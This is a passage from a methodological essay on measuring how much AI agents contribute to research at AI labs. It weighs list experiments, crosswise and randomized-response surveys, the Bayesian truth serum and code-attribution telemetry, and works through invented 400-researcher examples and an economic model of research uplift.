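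*The Extended Crosswise Model Adjusted for Random Answering* (Sayed, Cruyff and colleagues, 2024) reduces this noise by using a control question with a known answer. It draws on four doping surveys, each completed by 325 to 915 elite athletes. Each athlete memorised one of five numbers and then saw a second set of five, and the harmless statement was that the memorised number appeared in the second set. For the control question, "I am a licensed/accredited athlete" replaced the sensitive statement, and the second set contained either all of the original numbers or none of them, so the researchers knew the right answer for each person. Since random answerers are right half the time, doubling the share of wrong answers gives the share who answered at random.

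In the invented survey of 400, a control question of this kind would reduce the typical error from 6.6 points to about 5. But people may not be as careless with an innocuous question as with one that worries them. Some athletes also didn't know that their sports association had licensed them, so they may have answered wrongly while paying full attention. Sayed and colleagues' second method gives less weight to people who finished the survey implausibly fast. These fast responders' answers implied doping rates closer to 50%. Nobody knows how many of these athletes doped, so we can't tell from the surveys whether either correction makes the estimate more accurate.

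## List experiments

In a list experiment, which Judith Droitcour Miller introduced in 1984, people only have to count how many items on a list apply to them, whereas randomized response relies on them using a coin, die or birthday as instructed. *Understanding Labor Market Discrimination Against Transgender People* (2022) used lists in an online survey because chance devices are harder to manage online, people trust them less, and some ignore the instructions.

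A lab could randomly split its research staff in half and ask everyone how many of these statements were true of them last week:

- I had a one-to-one meeting with my manager.
- I reviewed a colleague's code.
- I interviewed a job candidate.
- I gave a talk outside the company.

Half of the researchers would see only these four statements, and the other half would also see "An agent finished a research task that I reported as mine." A researcher who sees the longer list and answers "three" doesn't reveal which three statements are true of them.

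### From counts to a percentage

Let Y be the number of ordinary statements that are true of a person, and let Z be 1 if the sensitive statement is true and 0 if it isn't. People with the short list report Y, and people with the long list report Y + Z. Because the split is random, the average of Y should be the same in both halves, apart from chance. The difference between the two averages therefore estimates π, the share of staff for whom the sensitive statement is true:

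π̂ = (average count on the long list) − (average count on the short list)

If the averages are 2.3 and 2.0, the estimate is 30%.

The ordinary statements hide people's answers, but they also add noise. If V is the variance of Y, c is the covariance of Y and Z, and each half has n people, the variance of the estimate is

V/n + (V + π(1 − π) + 2c)/n

Suppose the four ordinary statements are true of 90%, 80%, 20% and 10% of staff and are independent of one another and of the sensitive one. Then V is 0.09 + 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.5, and c is 0. With 200 people in each half and a true rate of 30%, the standard error is √(0.5/200 + 0.71/200) = 0.078, or 7.8 points. A direct question to the same 400 people would have a standard error of 2.3 points, and the list experiment would need about 4,600 people to match it.

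Surveying the entire research staff barely reduces the standard error, because randomly splitting them into groups still adds noise. Even if the 400 respondents are the whole staff, the standard error is 7.4 percentage points, according to a formula in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020).

### How the assumptions fail

Blair and Imai (2012), in *Statistical Analysis of List Experiments*, identify two assumptions behind the estimate. "No design effect" means that adding the sensitive statement doesn't change how many of the ordinary ones people count. "No liars" means that people who see the sensitive statement count it truthfully. They can misreport the ordinary statements, provided they would do so equally on both lists.

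A researcher for whom all five statements are true has a reason to lie, because answering "five" reveals that the sensitive statement is true. With the rates above, all four ordinary statements would be true of only about 1.4% of staff, so about one person in the long-list half would face this problem. Carelessly chosen statements make it much worse. If each of the four were true of 80% of staff, all four would be true of 41%. If everyone who should answer "five" then answered "four", a true rate of 30% would appear as 18%.

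Lower counts are also revealing. On the original list, the sensitive statement is true of 57% of people who truthfully answer "three" and 85% of those who truthfully answer "four". A researcher who works this out may lie, even though no answer below "five" proves that the statement is true of them.

At the other end, "none" reveals that no agent finished a task for that researcher. That would be awkward on a team that expects heavy AI use, while "five" would be awkward on a team that prizes independent work. *When Sensitivity Bias Varies Across Subgroups* (2024) warns that tests for liars can give wrong results when groups differ in this way, because the tests are based on the assumption that everyone wants to hide the same answer. *Robustness against lying of the confidence interval for a fraction of population* (2026) models both shame and boasting, but only for the crosswise model and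 only when the two are equally important. It leaves list experiments and unequal lying to future research.

An alarming item can also change how people answer the rest of the list. In a 1991 US survey that Blair and Imai reanalysed, 589 white respondents heard three things that might make them angry or upset, such as a higher tax on gasoline. Another 624 heard the same three plus "a black family moving next door to you". An extra item should not increase the share of people who answer "none", but that share was 1.4% for the short list and 3.0% for the long one. People may have found the other items less upsetting by comparison.

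Blair and Imai turned this reasoning into a test. If there is no design effect, the extra item raises each person's count by one or leaves it unchanged, which limits how far the two groups' distributions of answers can differ. In the 1991 data, a violation as large as the one they found would have a probability of 0.022 if there were no design effect. This was just below their threshold of 0.025, so they rejected the assumption of no design effect for that item. A second sensitive item, about affirmative action, passed the test.

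Passing the test is weak evidence that a list works. Suppose the lab's sensitive statement alarms a tenth of people into counting one statement too few. The estimate would fall from 30% to about 20%, but the expected number of "none" answers would be about five in the long-list half and three in the other, a difference that chance could easily produce. In Blair and Imai's simulations, the test was weakest when about half of respondents had the sensitive trait and the counts were in the middle of their range. In some conditions it had no power at all, even with a larger sample.

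### Careless counting

A longer list can produce higher counts even when the extra item is true of nobody. Kuhn and Vivyan's *The Misreporting Trade-Off Between List Experiments and Direct Questions in Practice* describes a 2020 study by Riambau and Ostwald that added such an item and found a significant positive difference in counts. Some people seem to choose a number according to the length of the list.

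The direction of the error depends on how careless respondents pick their number. If they pick at random from the available numbers, they average 2 on the four-item list and 2.5 on the five-item list. That difference of 0.5 pulls the estimate towards 50%, as random answers do in the crosswise model. If they always choose the highest number, the difference is 1, which pulls the estimate towards 100%. If they answer "two" on both lists, the difference is 0, which pulls it towards zero. If 10% of staff always chose the highest number, a true rate of 30% would appear as 37% and a true rate of 2% as nearly 12%. If the same 10% always answered "two", 30% would appear as 27%.

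*List Experiment Design, Non-Strategic Respondent Error, and Item Count Technique Estimators* (Ahlquist, 2018) describes a US survey with a list that combined abduction by extraterrestrials with four ordinary items: serving on a jury, undergoing a tax audit, having a flight cancelled and receiving telemarketing calls. Of the 1,528 people who saw all five items, 2.4% said that all five had happened to them in the same year. About the same share chose the maximum on lists about impersonating another voter (2.7%) and texting while driving (3.3%), although texting while driving is far more common.

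These few answers matter most when an analyst uses a more complex estimator than the difference in means. Blair and Imai recommend regression models that relate the sensitive answer to people's characteristics. A lab could use them to test, for example, whether junior staff are more likely to report an agent's work as their own. The most precise of these is a maximum likelihood model, which finds the rates that make the observed counts most probable. It treats everyone who gives the highest possible count as having told the truth about the sensitive item.

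Ahlquist tested this model on simulated surveys of 1,000 people in which 3% carelessly chose the maximum. When the true rate was about 12%, the model overestimated it by about 15 points, while the difference in means was off by less than half as much. In the survey about abduction, the difference in means was close to zero, but the model's estimate was far higher. Ahlquist advises against using the model when fewer than 20 to 25 people choose the maximum. The invented lab would expect about one such person, so it would have to use the difference in means.

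Careless counting also happens in interviews. In *(Mis)Measuring Sensitive Attitudes with the List Experiment*, Kramon and Weghorst (2019) used evidence from Kenya to study whether long or complex lists make people answer badly. According to Kuhn and Vivyan, respondents gave a count of harmless items and then answered a direct question about each one. The two totals differed in 60% of cases, more often among people with weaker numeracy and literacy. Lab researchers have the numeracy to count the items correctly, but they may not want to spend time doing it carefully.

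### When a higher estimate is a worse one

Kuhn and Vivyan found serious errors in relatively educated samples too. After the 2017 general elections, they ran list experiments in New Zealand and London to estimate the share of people who had not voted. They had official records of whether each respondent had voted, so they could calculate the estimate separately for voters and non-voters. If everyone had answered correctly, the estimate would have been 0% for voters and 100% for non-voters.

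The lists produced higher estimates of non-voting than direct questions did and passed the standard checks, so without the records they would have seemed to work. But they did not reduce the number of non-voters who passed as voters. The extra non-voting came from people who had voted, and overall the lists produced significantly more errors than the direct questions. Even on conservative assumptions, careless answering was twice as common as in earlier simulations. In London, respondents' reluctance to make an effort was an important cause.

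This result is less favourable than the Mississippi referendum study's, where the list experiment was 15 points off but still more accurate than the direct question. Kuhn and Vivyan expect lists to do better when a topic is more sensitive than voting or when more people have something to hide. Their model of the two kinds of error suggests roughly when each method is more accurate. If a share π of people have something to admit and a share θ of them deny it when asked directly, the direct question gets θπ of all answers wrong. If a share λ of people count at random and everyone else is honest, the list gets about λ/2 wrong, because random counters look like an even mixture of people who did it and people who didn't.

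If 10% of staff count at random, the list gets 5% of answers wrong. When 30% of staff have something to admit, a direct question does worse than the list if more than a sixth of those people deny it. When only 5% have something to admit, the direct question can't do worse, even if all of them deny it. Blair, Chou and Imai (2019), in *List Experiments with Measurement Error*, also warn that careless answers are especially misleading when a trait is rare, and offer statistical tools for detecting them. Rinken and colleagues' *Response Error in a List Experiment* cites a 2021 meta-analysis by Ehler and colleagues as one of a growing number of papers that raise concerns about such errors.

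### Thirty years of list experiments

Most list experiments have no official records to check against, so researchers usually compare their results with answers to direct questions. Blair, Coppock and Moor searched for every list experiment conducted up to the end of 2017. They found 487 and analysed the 264 that had both an estimate from a direct question and a prediction about which way people would misreport.

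In the 196 cases where researchers expected people to hide something, direct questions gave rates that averaged 3.5 percentage points lower than the lists did, according to the corrected figure in *Errata on Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*. In the 68 cases where they expected people to claim too much, direct questions gave rates about 12 points higher. The gaps varied by topic. People seemed to overstate their support for authoritarian regimes by about 14 points and understate vote buying by about 8, but there was hardly any gap for racial or religious prejudice.

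Blair and colleagues note that these gaps measure bias in direct questions only if the list experiments work. Of the 166 experiments with enough data for the design-effect test, 160 passed, though researchers may have left failed experiments unpublished. For a rare behaviour, the average gap of 3.5 points would also appear if nobody lied and 7% of people gave a random count.

The paper's theory of when people misreport can help a lab decide whether it needs a list experiment. Under this theory, respondents misreport only if they have someone in mind who might learn their answer, believe that this person could work it out, think they know which answer the person wants, and expect to suffer for giving a different one. If any of these conditions is missing, a direct question may be good enough. A researcher who thinks her manager will read the survey and wants to see independent work meets all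 four conditions for the statement about an agent's work, but she may meet none of them for "I used an agent last week".

The exact wording of the statement can matter a lot, as a Kenyan survey of 1,927 people shows. One list included receiving money from a party or politician during the 2007 election campaign, and another included voting for someone because of such money. The list and the direct question gave similar estimates for receiving money, but the list gave a clearly higher estimate for voting because of it. Staff at a lab might likewise readily admit using agents but hesitate to admit that an agent did work they took credit for.

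Even when a direct question is biased, a list experiment may be too noisy to improve on it. Using the average variance in their collection of 264 list experiments, Blair and colleagues calculate that a list experiment has about 14 times the variance of a direct question. With 1,000 respondents, a list experiment is likely to be closer to the truth only if the direct question is biased by more than 5.6 percentage points. By this standard, 98 of the 264 experiments were too small.

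For the invented lab with 400 researchers, the direct question would have to be off by about 7.5 points, meaning a quarter of those with something to admit would have to deny it. Showing that people are hiding something would require a larger bias. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the list and the direct question, the bias would have to be about 22 points, with nearly three quarters of these people denying it. A list experiment wouldn't be useful for comparing teams, because even with 2,000 respondents, two groups must differ by more than 20 points for it to detect the difference reliably.

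### Improvements and their costs

Surveyors can reduce the noise or the effect of careless answers in several ways. The table applies four of them to the lab with 400 researchers and a true rate of 30%, assuming honest and careful answers.

| Design | Standard error | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard list | 7.8 points | |
| Two ordinary statements that exclude each other | 5.3 points | Counts reveal more about individuals |
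| Double list | About 5.5 points | A second list, and everyone sees the sensitive statement |
| Direct question, with the list for those who say no | 7.1 points | Staff must face the direct question |
| Placebo statement on the short list | 7.8 points | Careless answers bias the estimate towards zero |

The 5.3 points come from replacing the statements about reviewing code and interviewing candidates with "I worked mostly from home" and "I worked mostly in the office". Nearly everyone would count exactly one of these, so the pair adds almost no noise, and V falls from 0.5 to 0.18. In the studies that Blair and colleagues reviewed, choosing the ordinary items carefully reduced the variance of the estimate by 40% to 55%. But the new list protects respondents less, because the sensitive statement would be true of 80% of people who answer "three", up from 57%, and of everyone who answers "four".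 A pair of statements with a weaker negative correlation would reduce noise less but protect respondents better.

In a double list, everyone answers two lists with different ordinary statements. Half see the sensitive statement on list A and half on list B, and the analyst averages the two differences. This roughly halves the variance. The design works best when people who have high counts on one list also have them on the other, because they then raise the long-list average for one list and the short-list average for the other, and the effects partly cancel. The extra list gives people more chance to get careless, and those who see the sensitive statement on the first list may be more guarded on the second.

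Aronow and colleagues proposed in 2015 to combine the list with a direct question. The analyst believes everyone who admits the behaviour directly and uses the list only to estimate how many of the others did it. If p is the share who admit it and q is the list estimate among the rest, the combined estimate is

p + (1 − p)q

If 15% of staff admit the behaviour when asked directly, and the list experiment puts the rate at 17.6% among the other 85%, the combined estimate is 30%. Combining the two methods reduced the variance by 12% to 50% in one set of applications. The estimate is too high if anyone falsely admits the behaviour, which could happen at a lab where heavy AI use earns respect. Blair and Imai advise asking the direct question after the list so that it doesn't affect the counts respondents give.

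Asking both questions also provides a check. Among people who admit the behaviour directly, the average count should be 1 higher with the long list than with the short one. In this lab, only 60 people would admit it, 30 with each list, so the standard error of the difference would be about 0.18 and the check would detect only a severe failure.

A placebo statement is one that everyone knows to be false, such as "I worked at our Antarctic office". Adding it to the short list makes both lists the same length, so people who choose a number based on the list's length no longer create a difference between the average counts. The remaining error may be more tolerable. If 10% of staff choose a number at random, a true rate of 2% appears as 1.8% with the placebo and nearly 7% without it, but a true rate of 30% appears as 27% with the placebo. A silly statement may also make some people take the survey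 less seriously.

*Eliciting Information from Sensitive Survey Questions* (2020) instead proposes dropping the assumption that people answer truthfully and estimating how often they misreport along with the rate itself. This takes at least three ordinary questions. A lab with 400 researchers would be estimating more unknowns from data that already leave a wide margin of error when estimating only one.

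## Why hiding individual answers solves only part of the problem

List experiments and randomized response both conceal what each person did. For either method to give a lab a better figure than a direct question, four things have to be true:

- Staff know the true answer.
- People who misreport it do so because someone could find out what they said.
- They all misreport in the same direction.
- The lab has enough staff to estimate the rate precisely.

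Each of these premises holds for some questions, but they rarely all hold for the question outsiders most want answered, which is how much of the research AI does.

### What staff don't know

Hiding individual answers doesn't correct honest mistakes. If a researcher believes that agents did 40% of her usual work when they did 25%, she will say 40% whoever asks, even if a random number disguises her answer. The survey would measure what staff believe, with noise added by the random numbers.

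People can misremember what AI did even on small pieces of work. For *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) asked 184 people to come up with ideas for solving problems such as plastic waste in the ocean, and then to write a sentence about each. A chatbot helped with some of the ideas and sentences. A week later, participants tried to recall which ones they had produced with AI. If the chatbot had helped with the idea but not the sentence, the odds of remembering the idea's source correctly were 95% lower than if the person had done both alone. Someone who would otherwise be right 19 times out of 20 would be right about half the time. Participants also overestimated how accurate their memories were.

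People's memory was worst when they had done one step themselves and AI had helped with the other. Much work at AL2 and AL3 is mixed like this, so lab staff's reports may be least reliable in the middle of the automation scale. But staff probably remember a month-long experiment better than a one-sentence idea.

People are also poor at predicting when they will use AI. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), almost no participants said they would use it to find another word for "enjoy", but 54% did. Staff may make the same mistake if a survey asks what they usually do instead of what they did last week.

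When people underreport their AI use, it can be hard to tell whether they have forgotten it or are embarrassed by it. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) compared people's descriptions of their AI use with chat histories they had donated. Some used AI as an "oracle" for subjective personal questions. When such a use was among a person's three most common, they ranked it near the bottom or left it out 49% of the time, compared with 19% for other uses. After seeing how their histories had been classified, 92% agreed that the classification was accurate. An indirect question, which hides individual answers, would have helped only with people who remembered these uses but chose not to report them.

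### Who benefits from the cover

A researcher who wants the published figure to stay below a safety threshold still has the same reason to lie when individual answers are hidden. Hiding them also makes lying less risky, because nobody can compare her answer with the logs.

Hiding individual answers can also make a false answer count for more. Cheu, Smith and Ullman explain in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* (2019) that an analyst has to scale up randomized answers to correct for the noise, which also scales up the influence of anyone who ignores the instructions. With Warner's spinner at p = 0.7, the analyst divides by 0.4, so each answer has 2.5 times its normal weight.

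Suppose 20 of a lab's 400 researchers want to raise the estimate, and the sensitive statement is false for all of them. The table shows how far they could move it on average under the designs from the last two sections.

| Method | What the 20 people do | Rise in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | Say "yes" | 5 points |
| Forced response with a die | Say "yes" whatever they roll | 6.3 points |
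| Crosswise, p = 0.25 | Always choose "exactly one" | 7.5 points |
| Warner, p = 0.7 | Say "yes" wherever the spinner points | 8.8 points |
| List experiment | Answer "five" on the long list and "none" on the short one | 25 points |

The list experiment does so badly because one person can change a count by several units. The 20 people would need to recognise the design, which shouldn't be hard for researchers at a frontier lab. The analyst might notice ten people answering "five" when only about one should, but the group could avoid this by moving each count by one, which would still raise the estimate by 10 points.

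Cheu and colleagues prove that every accurate method in which people randomize their own answers and submit them once has this problem. For some tasks it gets worse as the number of possible answers grows, which is a reason not to randomize a choice among six automation levels. One remedy they suggest is software that enforces the randomization. People could still lie about their answers, but they couldn't fake the die roll, so the 20 people could move the estimate by only 5 points, as with a direct question. But staff would have to trust the software not to keep their true answers.

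There is no evidence that lab staff have tried any of this. But a lab can't assume that an indirect survey is the cautious choice when the total could trigger a delay or regulation.

### Errors in both directions

Most studies that favour indirect questioning compare it with a direct question and treat the higher rate as more accurate. This "more is better" assumption makes sense if people under-report what they did but never over-report it. People seem to do both when asked about AI use at work. Fortune (2025) reports a survey in which 28.4% of Gen Z workers said they exaggerate their AI use to some people, and 13.5% said they downplay it to others. In a survey described in TechRadar's *You may lose your job to an engineer who uses AI*, one in six US workers said they lie about using AI to meet expectations.

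Suppose AI led a main task last week for 30% of a lab's researchers. A fifth of them deny it, which takes 6 points off the total. A tenth of the other 70% falsely claim it, which adds 7. The direct question gives 31%, close to the true figure, even though 13% of the answers are false.

An indirect method that eliminated both kinds of lie would return 30%. Because this differs from the direct question's result by only one point, the lab might conclude that its staff are honest. A method that eliminated only the denials would return 37%. Under the "more is better" assumption, it would be judged better than the direct question, although its result is further from the truth.

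The two errors may not keep cancelling out. If the lab scrapped a leaderboard of AI use and the number of false claims halved, the direct figure would fall to 27.5% even though AI was doing the same work as before. Published trends are similarly ambiguous. According to Fortune (2026), the share of US workers who admit to passing off AI-generated work as their own fell from 48.7% to 32.5% in a year, which could mean that fewer people do it or that fewer admit it.

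Careless answers can make an indirect method look better in the same way. In New Zealand, Kuhn and Vivyan's list experiment came closer to the true rate of non-voting than the direct question did. But this was only because it wrongly counted 7.5% of actual voters as non-voters, compared with 0.2% for the direct question.

List experiments don't always produce false admissions. Wolter and Diekmann, in *False Positives and the “More-Is-Better” Assumption in Sensitive Question Research*, surveyed 2,607 students in Germany and 3,203 people in Switzerland about three conditions that practically nobody there has, such as dengue fever. The crosswise model produced estimates as high as 15%, while the average list estimate was not significantly different from zero. Walzenbach and Hinz (2023) argue that nearly all crosswise studies have judged the model too favourably by comparing it with direct questions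 about rare, undesirable behaviour.

### What 400 people can show

Even if staff know the truth and only ever deny it, a lab may be too small to find out. Suppose it randomly assigns 200 of its 400 researchers to a direct question and 200 to a crosswise question with p = 0.25, and the true rate is 30%. The standard errors are 3.2 and 6.9 points, so the standard error of the difference is

√(3.2² + 6.9²) = 7.6 points

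The gap must be about 2.8 times the standard error, or 21 points, to have an 80% chance of being detected at the usual 5% significance level. A gap that large would arise only if about 70% of the researchers with something to admit denied it.

Gaps that large are unusual. Blair and colleagues found that the bias in direct questions is typically under 10 points. The lab would have about a 25% chance of detecting a 10-point gap, and would need roughly 1,800 researchers to raise that chance to 80%. Finding no significant difference would therefore be weak evidence that researchers had answered the direct question honestly.

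Assigning more people to the noisier question, as Wolter and Diekmann did, helps only a little. At the lab, even the best split would reduce the smallest detectable gap from 21 points to 20. Asking everyone both questions would reduce it to about 13, because each person serves as their own comparison. But people who answer one question falsely may also answer the other falsely to stay consistent.

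Even if all 400 researchers answer the crosswise question, the noise from the birthdays leaves a standard error of 4.3 points. For a team of eight, the standard error is 31 points, so the result is useless even if every member answers honestly. A comparison between two teams of 40 would reliably detect only gaps of about 54 points or more.

Repeating the survey can average out the noise, but it also gradually reveals each person's true answer. If all 400 researchers used Warner's spinner every month for a year, the standard error of the yearly average would fall from 5.7 points to 1.7. But if the statement is true of 30% of researchers, someone whose true answer stayed the same and who said "yes" in 9 of the 12 months would have about a 99% chance of being one of them. The lab could prevent this by not linking each person's answers from month to month, but staff would have to believe that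 it wasn't.

The birthday in a crosswise question doesn't change, so asking the same question every month leaves most of the noise in place. But repeating it makes changes easier to measure, because a person's response changes only when their true answer to the sensitive question does. For the same reason, anyone who can link a person's responses across months can tell when that answer has changed. If agents are taking over more work each month, an observer can easily guess that they now do more of that person's work.

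### Questions that suit indirect methods

A defender of indirect questioning could accept all this and reply that a lab should use it only for narrow yes/no questions. For example, a lab might ask whether each statement was true at least once in the past month:

- I presented an agent's work as my own without disclosing it.
- I merged code that no human had read.
- Someone pressed me to report more AI use than I thought was accurate.

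People usually know the answers to these, can lose something by admitting them, and have little reason to claim them falsely.

Some evidence suggests that people hide their use of AI. *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that Peking University researchers examined more than 75,000 scientific papers and found that only 76 disclosed the use of AI writing tools, about one in 40 of the papers they suspected of using them. *How vulnerable are UK universities to cheating with new GenAI tools?* (Newton, 2025) cites a study in Vietnam in which 9.6% of students admitted cheating with ChatGPT when asked directly, while a list experiment put the rate at 23.7%.

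Nobody checked the Vietnamese answers against the truth, so carelessness could explain some of the gap. It would explain the whole gap only if about 35% of students picked a count at random, or 16% chose the highest number on either list. That much carelessness is possible, but it seems more likely that at least some students were hiding something.

A lab could easily copy two changes from Newton's own list experiment, which estimated that 22% of UK undergraduates had cheated with AI in a year. In the pilot, people were asked how many of six statements were true. Only the fifth was, and many people answered "5", the number of that statement, instead of "1". Newton then added an example to the instructions and labelled the statements with letters instead of numbers. The long list in the main survey had seven statements, and Newton combined the lowest and highest answers into a single option,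 "0 or 7", so that neither answer would reveal whether someone had cheated.

Newton left students to decide for themselves what counted as cheating. A lab should avoid this by using clearer wording, such as "code that no human had read" instead of "code without proper review".

The three statements for the lab are not equally suited to indirect questioning. The one about unread code is the clearest, although a lab with good review records may not need to ask. Presenting an agent's work as one's own is sensitive only where people expect disclosure, and if agents do most of the coding, staff may admit it freely. Pressure to exaggerate is the best suited, since there may be no record of it and the person applying it may be the respondent's manager. However, someone who wants to discredit the lab's figures could falsely report such pressure. All three statements could help an analyst decide how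 far to trust answers about how much research AI does, though none of them measures that amount.

### Asking about colleagues

A survey can also avoid asking for confessions by asking each researcher how many colleagues did something. This assumes that people can see what their colleagues do and that everyone's behaviour is equally visible. The University of Chicago survey shows the difficulty, since 60% of students said they used AI but 90% said they believed the average student did. The Hechinger Report points out that students hear others talking about ChatGPT and see it open on laptops, which can make it seem more common than it is. Students also tend to overestimate how much their peers drink.

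A lab's figures could be distorted just as much if some researchers' AI use is more visible to colleagues than others'. Suppose 100 researchers use agents heavily and talk about it, so that 30 colleagues know how each of them works. The other 300 use agents less and talk less about how they work, so only 10 colleagues know how each of them works. If everyone reports accurately on the people they know about, half of the reports will be about heavy users, who are only a quarter of the staff.

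Asking people about their colleagues works best for visible behaviour, which people have the least reason to conceal. Colleagues may not know who merged code without reading it. If they do know, and the team has only four people, reporting it comes close to informing on someone. The method also lets anyone who wants to shift the total misreport several people's behaviour instead of only their own.

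### Paying for honest answers

The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, rewards honesty without anyone knowing the truth. Respondents answer a question about themselves and predict how others will answer. An answer then scores well if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

score = ln(actual share giving the answer / average predicted share)

If 30% of researchers say "yes" and the average prediction was that 20% would, a "yes" scores ln(0.3/0.2) = 0.41 and a "no" scores ln(0.7/0.8) = −0.13. The average is a geometric mean, and respondents also earn points for accurate predictions.

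The method assumes that people treat their own experience as evidence about others. A researcher who merged code without reading it will tend to think this is more common than her colleagues do, so she should expect "yes" to be more common than the group predicts on average. Honesty is then her best strategy, provided that the others are honest too, everyone starts from the same background beliefs, the group is large, and she cares more about the score than about what she would gain by lying.

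In 2012, Prelec and two colleagues used the method to ask more than 2,000 US psychologists about questionable research practices. They told one group that the size of a donation to a charity of the respondent's choice would depend on how truthful the answers were. In that group, 22.5% admitted stopping data collection early because they had the result they wanted, compared with 15.6% of the control group. Admissions of falsifying data were also higher, at 1.7% compared with 0.6%, though that difference could be due to chance. Admission rates hardly differed for practices that psychologists considered easy to defend.

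This looks like the effect a truth serum should have, but the researchers assumed that higher rates were more valid, without an independent record of what anyone had done. They also couldn't separate the effect of the incentive from the effect of asking people to be truthful.

The psychologists also estimated how many of their peers had engaged in each practice and how many of those would admit it. Dividing the admission rate by the estimated share who would admit it gives another estimate of the true rate, but the result is very sensitive to that guess. If 12% of a lab's staff admit to merging unread code and their colleagues think 40% of those who did it would admit it, the estimated true rate is 30%, but a guess of 60% would lower it to 20%.

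A smaller survey by the same team asked 133 people at a conference about 25 practices. Those who could answer only "yes" or "no" admitted to an average of 3.8, while those who could choose "once or twice" or a higher frequency admitted to 6.0. Some people who had done something once evidently answered "no", so the lab's three statements should include the words "at least once".

In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, Weaver and Prelec (2013) tested the scoring method mainly by asking people what they recognised, a much simpler question than how far an agent led an experiment. At a lab, the truth serum would reward a researcher for sincerely reporting a mistaken belief. A small payment or donation is also unlikely to sway someone who thinks the total will affect the value of their shares or the safety of the next model.

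## What usage records and code counts measure

A lab can use telemetry to learn some things about AI's role in its research without relying on what researchers report. Researchers who are embarrassed about using agents can't easily keep that use out of the logs. But someone still has to decide what to count, and a small change in the counting rule can change the result a lot.

### Code

Anthropic can attribute to Claude more than 80% of the lines merged into its production code. Its leaders have also estimated a share of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. Anthropic considers the lower figure conservative because its attribution system has gaps and the lines it doesn't attribute to Claude include code that other programs generated.

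Suppose a lab merges 100,000 lines in a month. Its system attributes 81,000 to Claude and misses another 4,000 that Claude wrote. Other programs generated 9,000, and people typed the remaining 6,000. The published share would be 81%, but Claude wrote 93% of the lines written by either Claude or a person (85,000 of 91,000). The published share could also be too high, since Anthropic doesn't explain who gets credit for a line that Claude drafted and an engineer then rewrote.

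Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Elsewhere, the same article uses 2021 to 2025 as the baseline. The two baselines give different multiples because output per engineer was flat until 2024 and rose during 2025. If output in 2025 averaged 1.7 times the earlier level, 8 times the 2024 level would be about 7 times the five-year average.

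Average output per person also depends on how many people are counted. Anthropic divides by "active contributors", meaning anyone who has contributed code in the past twelve months. Suppose 100 engineers merge 1,000 lines each per week, and agents then enable 100 salespeople to merge 100 lines each. The company produces 10% more code, but the average per contributor falls from 1,000 lines to 550. Hiring fewer beginners could raise the average. *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026) reports that the junior share of Anthropic's technical hires fell from 27% to 9% as its use of agents grew.

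Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, partly avoid this problem by following the same employees over time. They found that output rose as employees adopted new AI tools. This is better evidence than a company average, but employees choose when to adopt a tool and may do so just when they have a lot of code to write.

AI may also use more lines to do the same job. Ten developers in METR's 2025 trial, who did some jobs with AI and some without, added about 1.8 times as much code per job when they could use AI (95% range 1.2 to 2.6), though the tools they used are now old. A lab could measure this today by sampling code from people and from AI, having a model delete every line it can without changing what the code does, and comparing how much of each is left.

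Some of the extra code has little to do with research, because Anthropic's codebase includes the products it sells, such as coding tools. Other code does jobs that people had put off for years. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes may have been worth making, but nobody would have assigned an engineer to them for that long.

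An alternative measure counts human-equivalent hours instead of lines. Epoch AI had three AI models review 7,524 changes merged into OpenAI's public Codex code between April 2025 and June 2026 and estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each one without AI. On a small but growing fraction of days, a single contributor merged work that would have taken more than 24 hours by these estimates. Padding a change with needless lines shouldn't affect this measure much, but the measure depends on the models' estimates.

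### From eight times the code to research uplift

Eight times the code doesn't mean eight times the research, because researchers also read, plan and discuss results. Thomas Kwa of METR used a standard economic model to estimate how much more research each person does. In its simplest form,

research output = C^α × N^(1 − α)

where C is the amount of code, N is the amount of all other work, and α is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets α at 0.5, roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable. He assumes that AI doesn't help with the other work, so N stays the same. If C rises eightfold, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5 = √8, or about 2.8. This is an estimate of what Redwood calls serial labor acceleration, so AI progress as a whole would speed up by less.

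The simple form assumes a particular answer to the question of how well extra code can replace other work. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is 0, code and other work are like left and right shoes, and more of one is useless without more of the other. When σ is very high, either can replace the other. The formula above is the case where σ is 1. For other values, if AI makes each hour of coding s times as productive and researchers divide their time as well as possible, the uplift U and the increase in code M are

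U = [α·s^(σ − 1) + (1 − α)]^(1/(σ − 1))

M = s^σ × U^(1 − σ)

Setting M to 8 and α to 0.5 gives these results:

| σ | Coding speedup per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Research uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.7 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.9 |

The uplift barely depends on how easily code can replace other work, because researchers shift their time between the two. If code is of little use without more of the other work, researchers spend less time coding. They can then produce eight times the code only if AI has made coding enormously faster, which frees a lot of time for everything else. If code can easily replace other work, researchers spend most of their time coding, so a much smaller speedup explains the same eightfold increase. Each hour of coding then benefits less from AI, but researchers spend more hours coding.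 Around σ = 1, these effects cancel almost exactly when code increases by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and Anthropic's figure happens to be close to that.

The model also rules out some values of σ. If σ were 0, researchers would need code and other work in fixed proportions. They could at most double the time they spend on other work, from half their week to all of it, so they would want no more than twice the code. An eightfold increase would mean that much of the code was useless.

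The result depends far more on α, the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. The simple formula gives an uplift of 1.9 if that share was 30% and 4.3 if it was 70%. The uplift is below 2 whenever the share was under a third. Kwa acknowledges substantial uncertainty about α, which Anthropic could reduce by publishing how its researchers spent their time in 2024.

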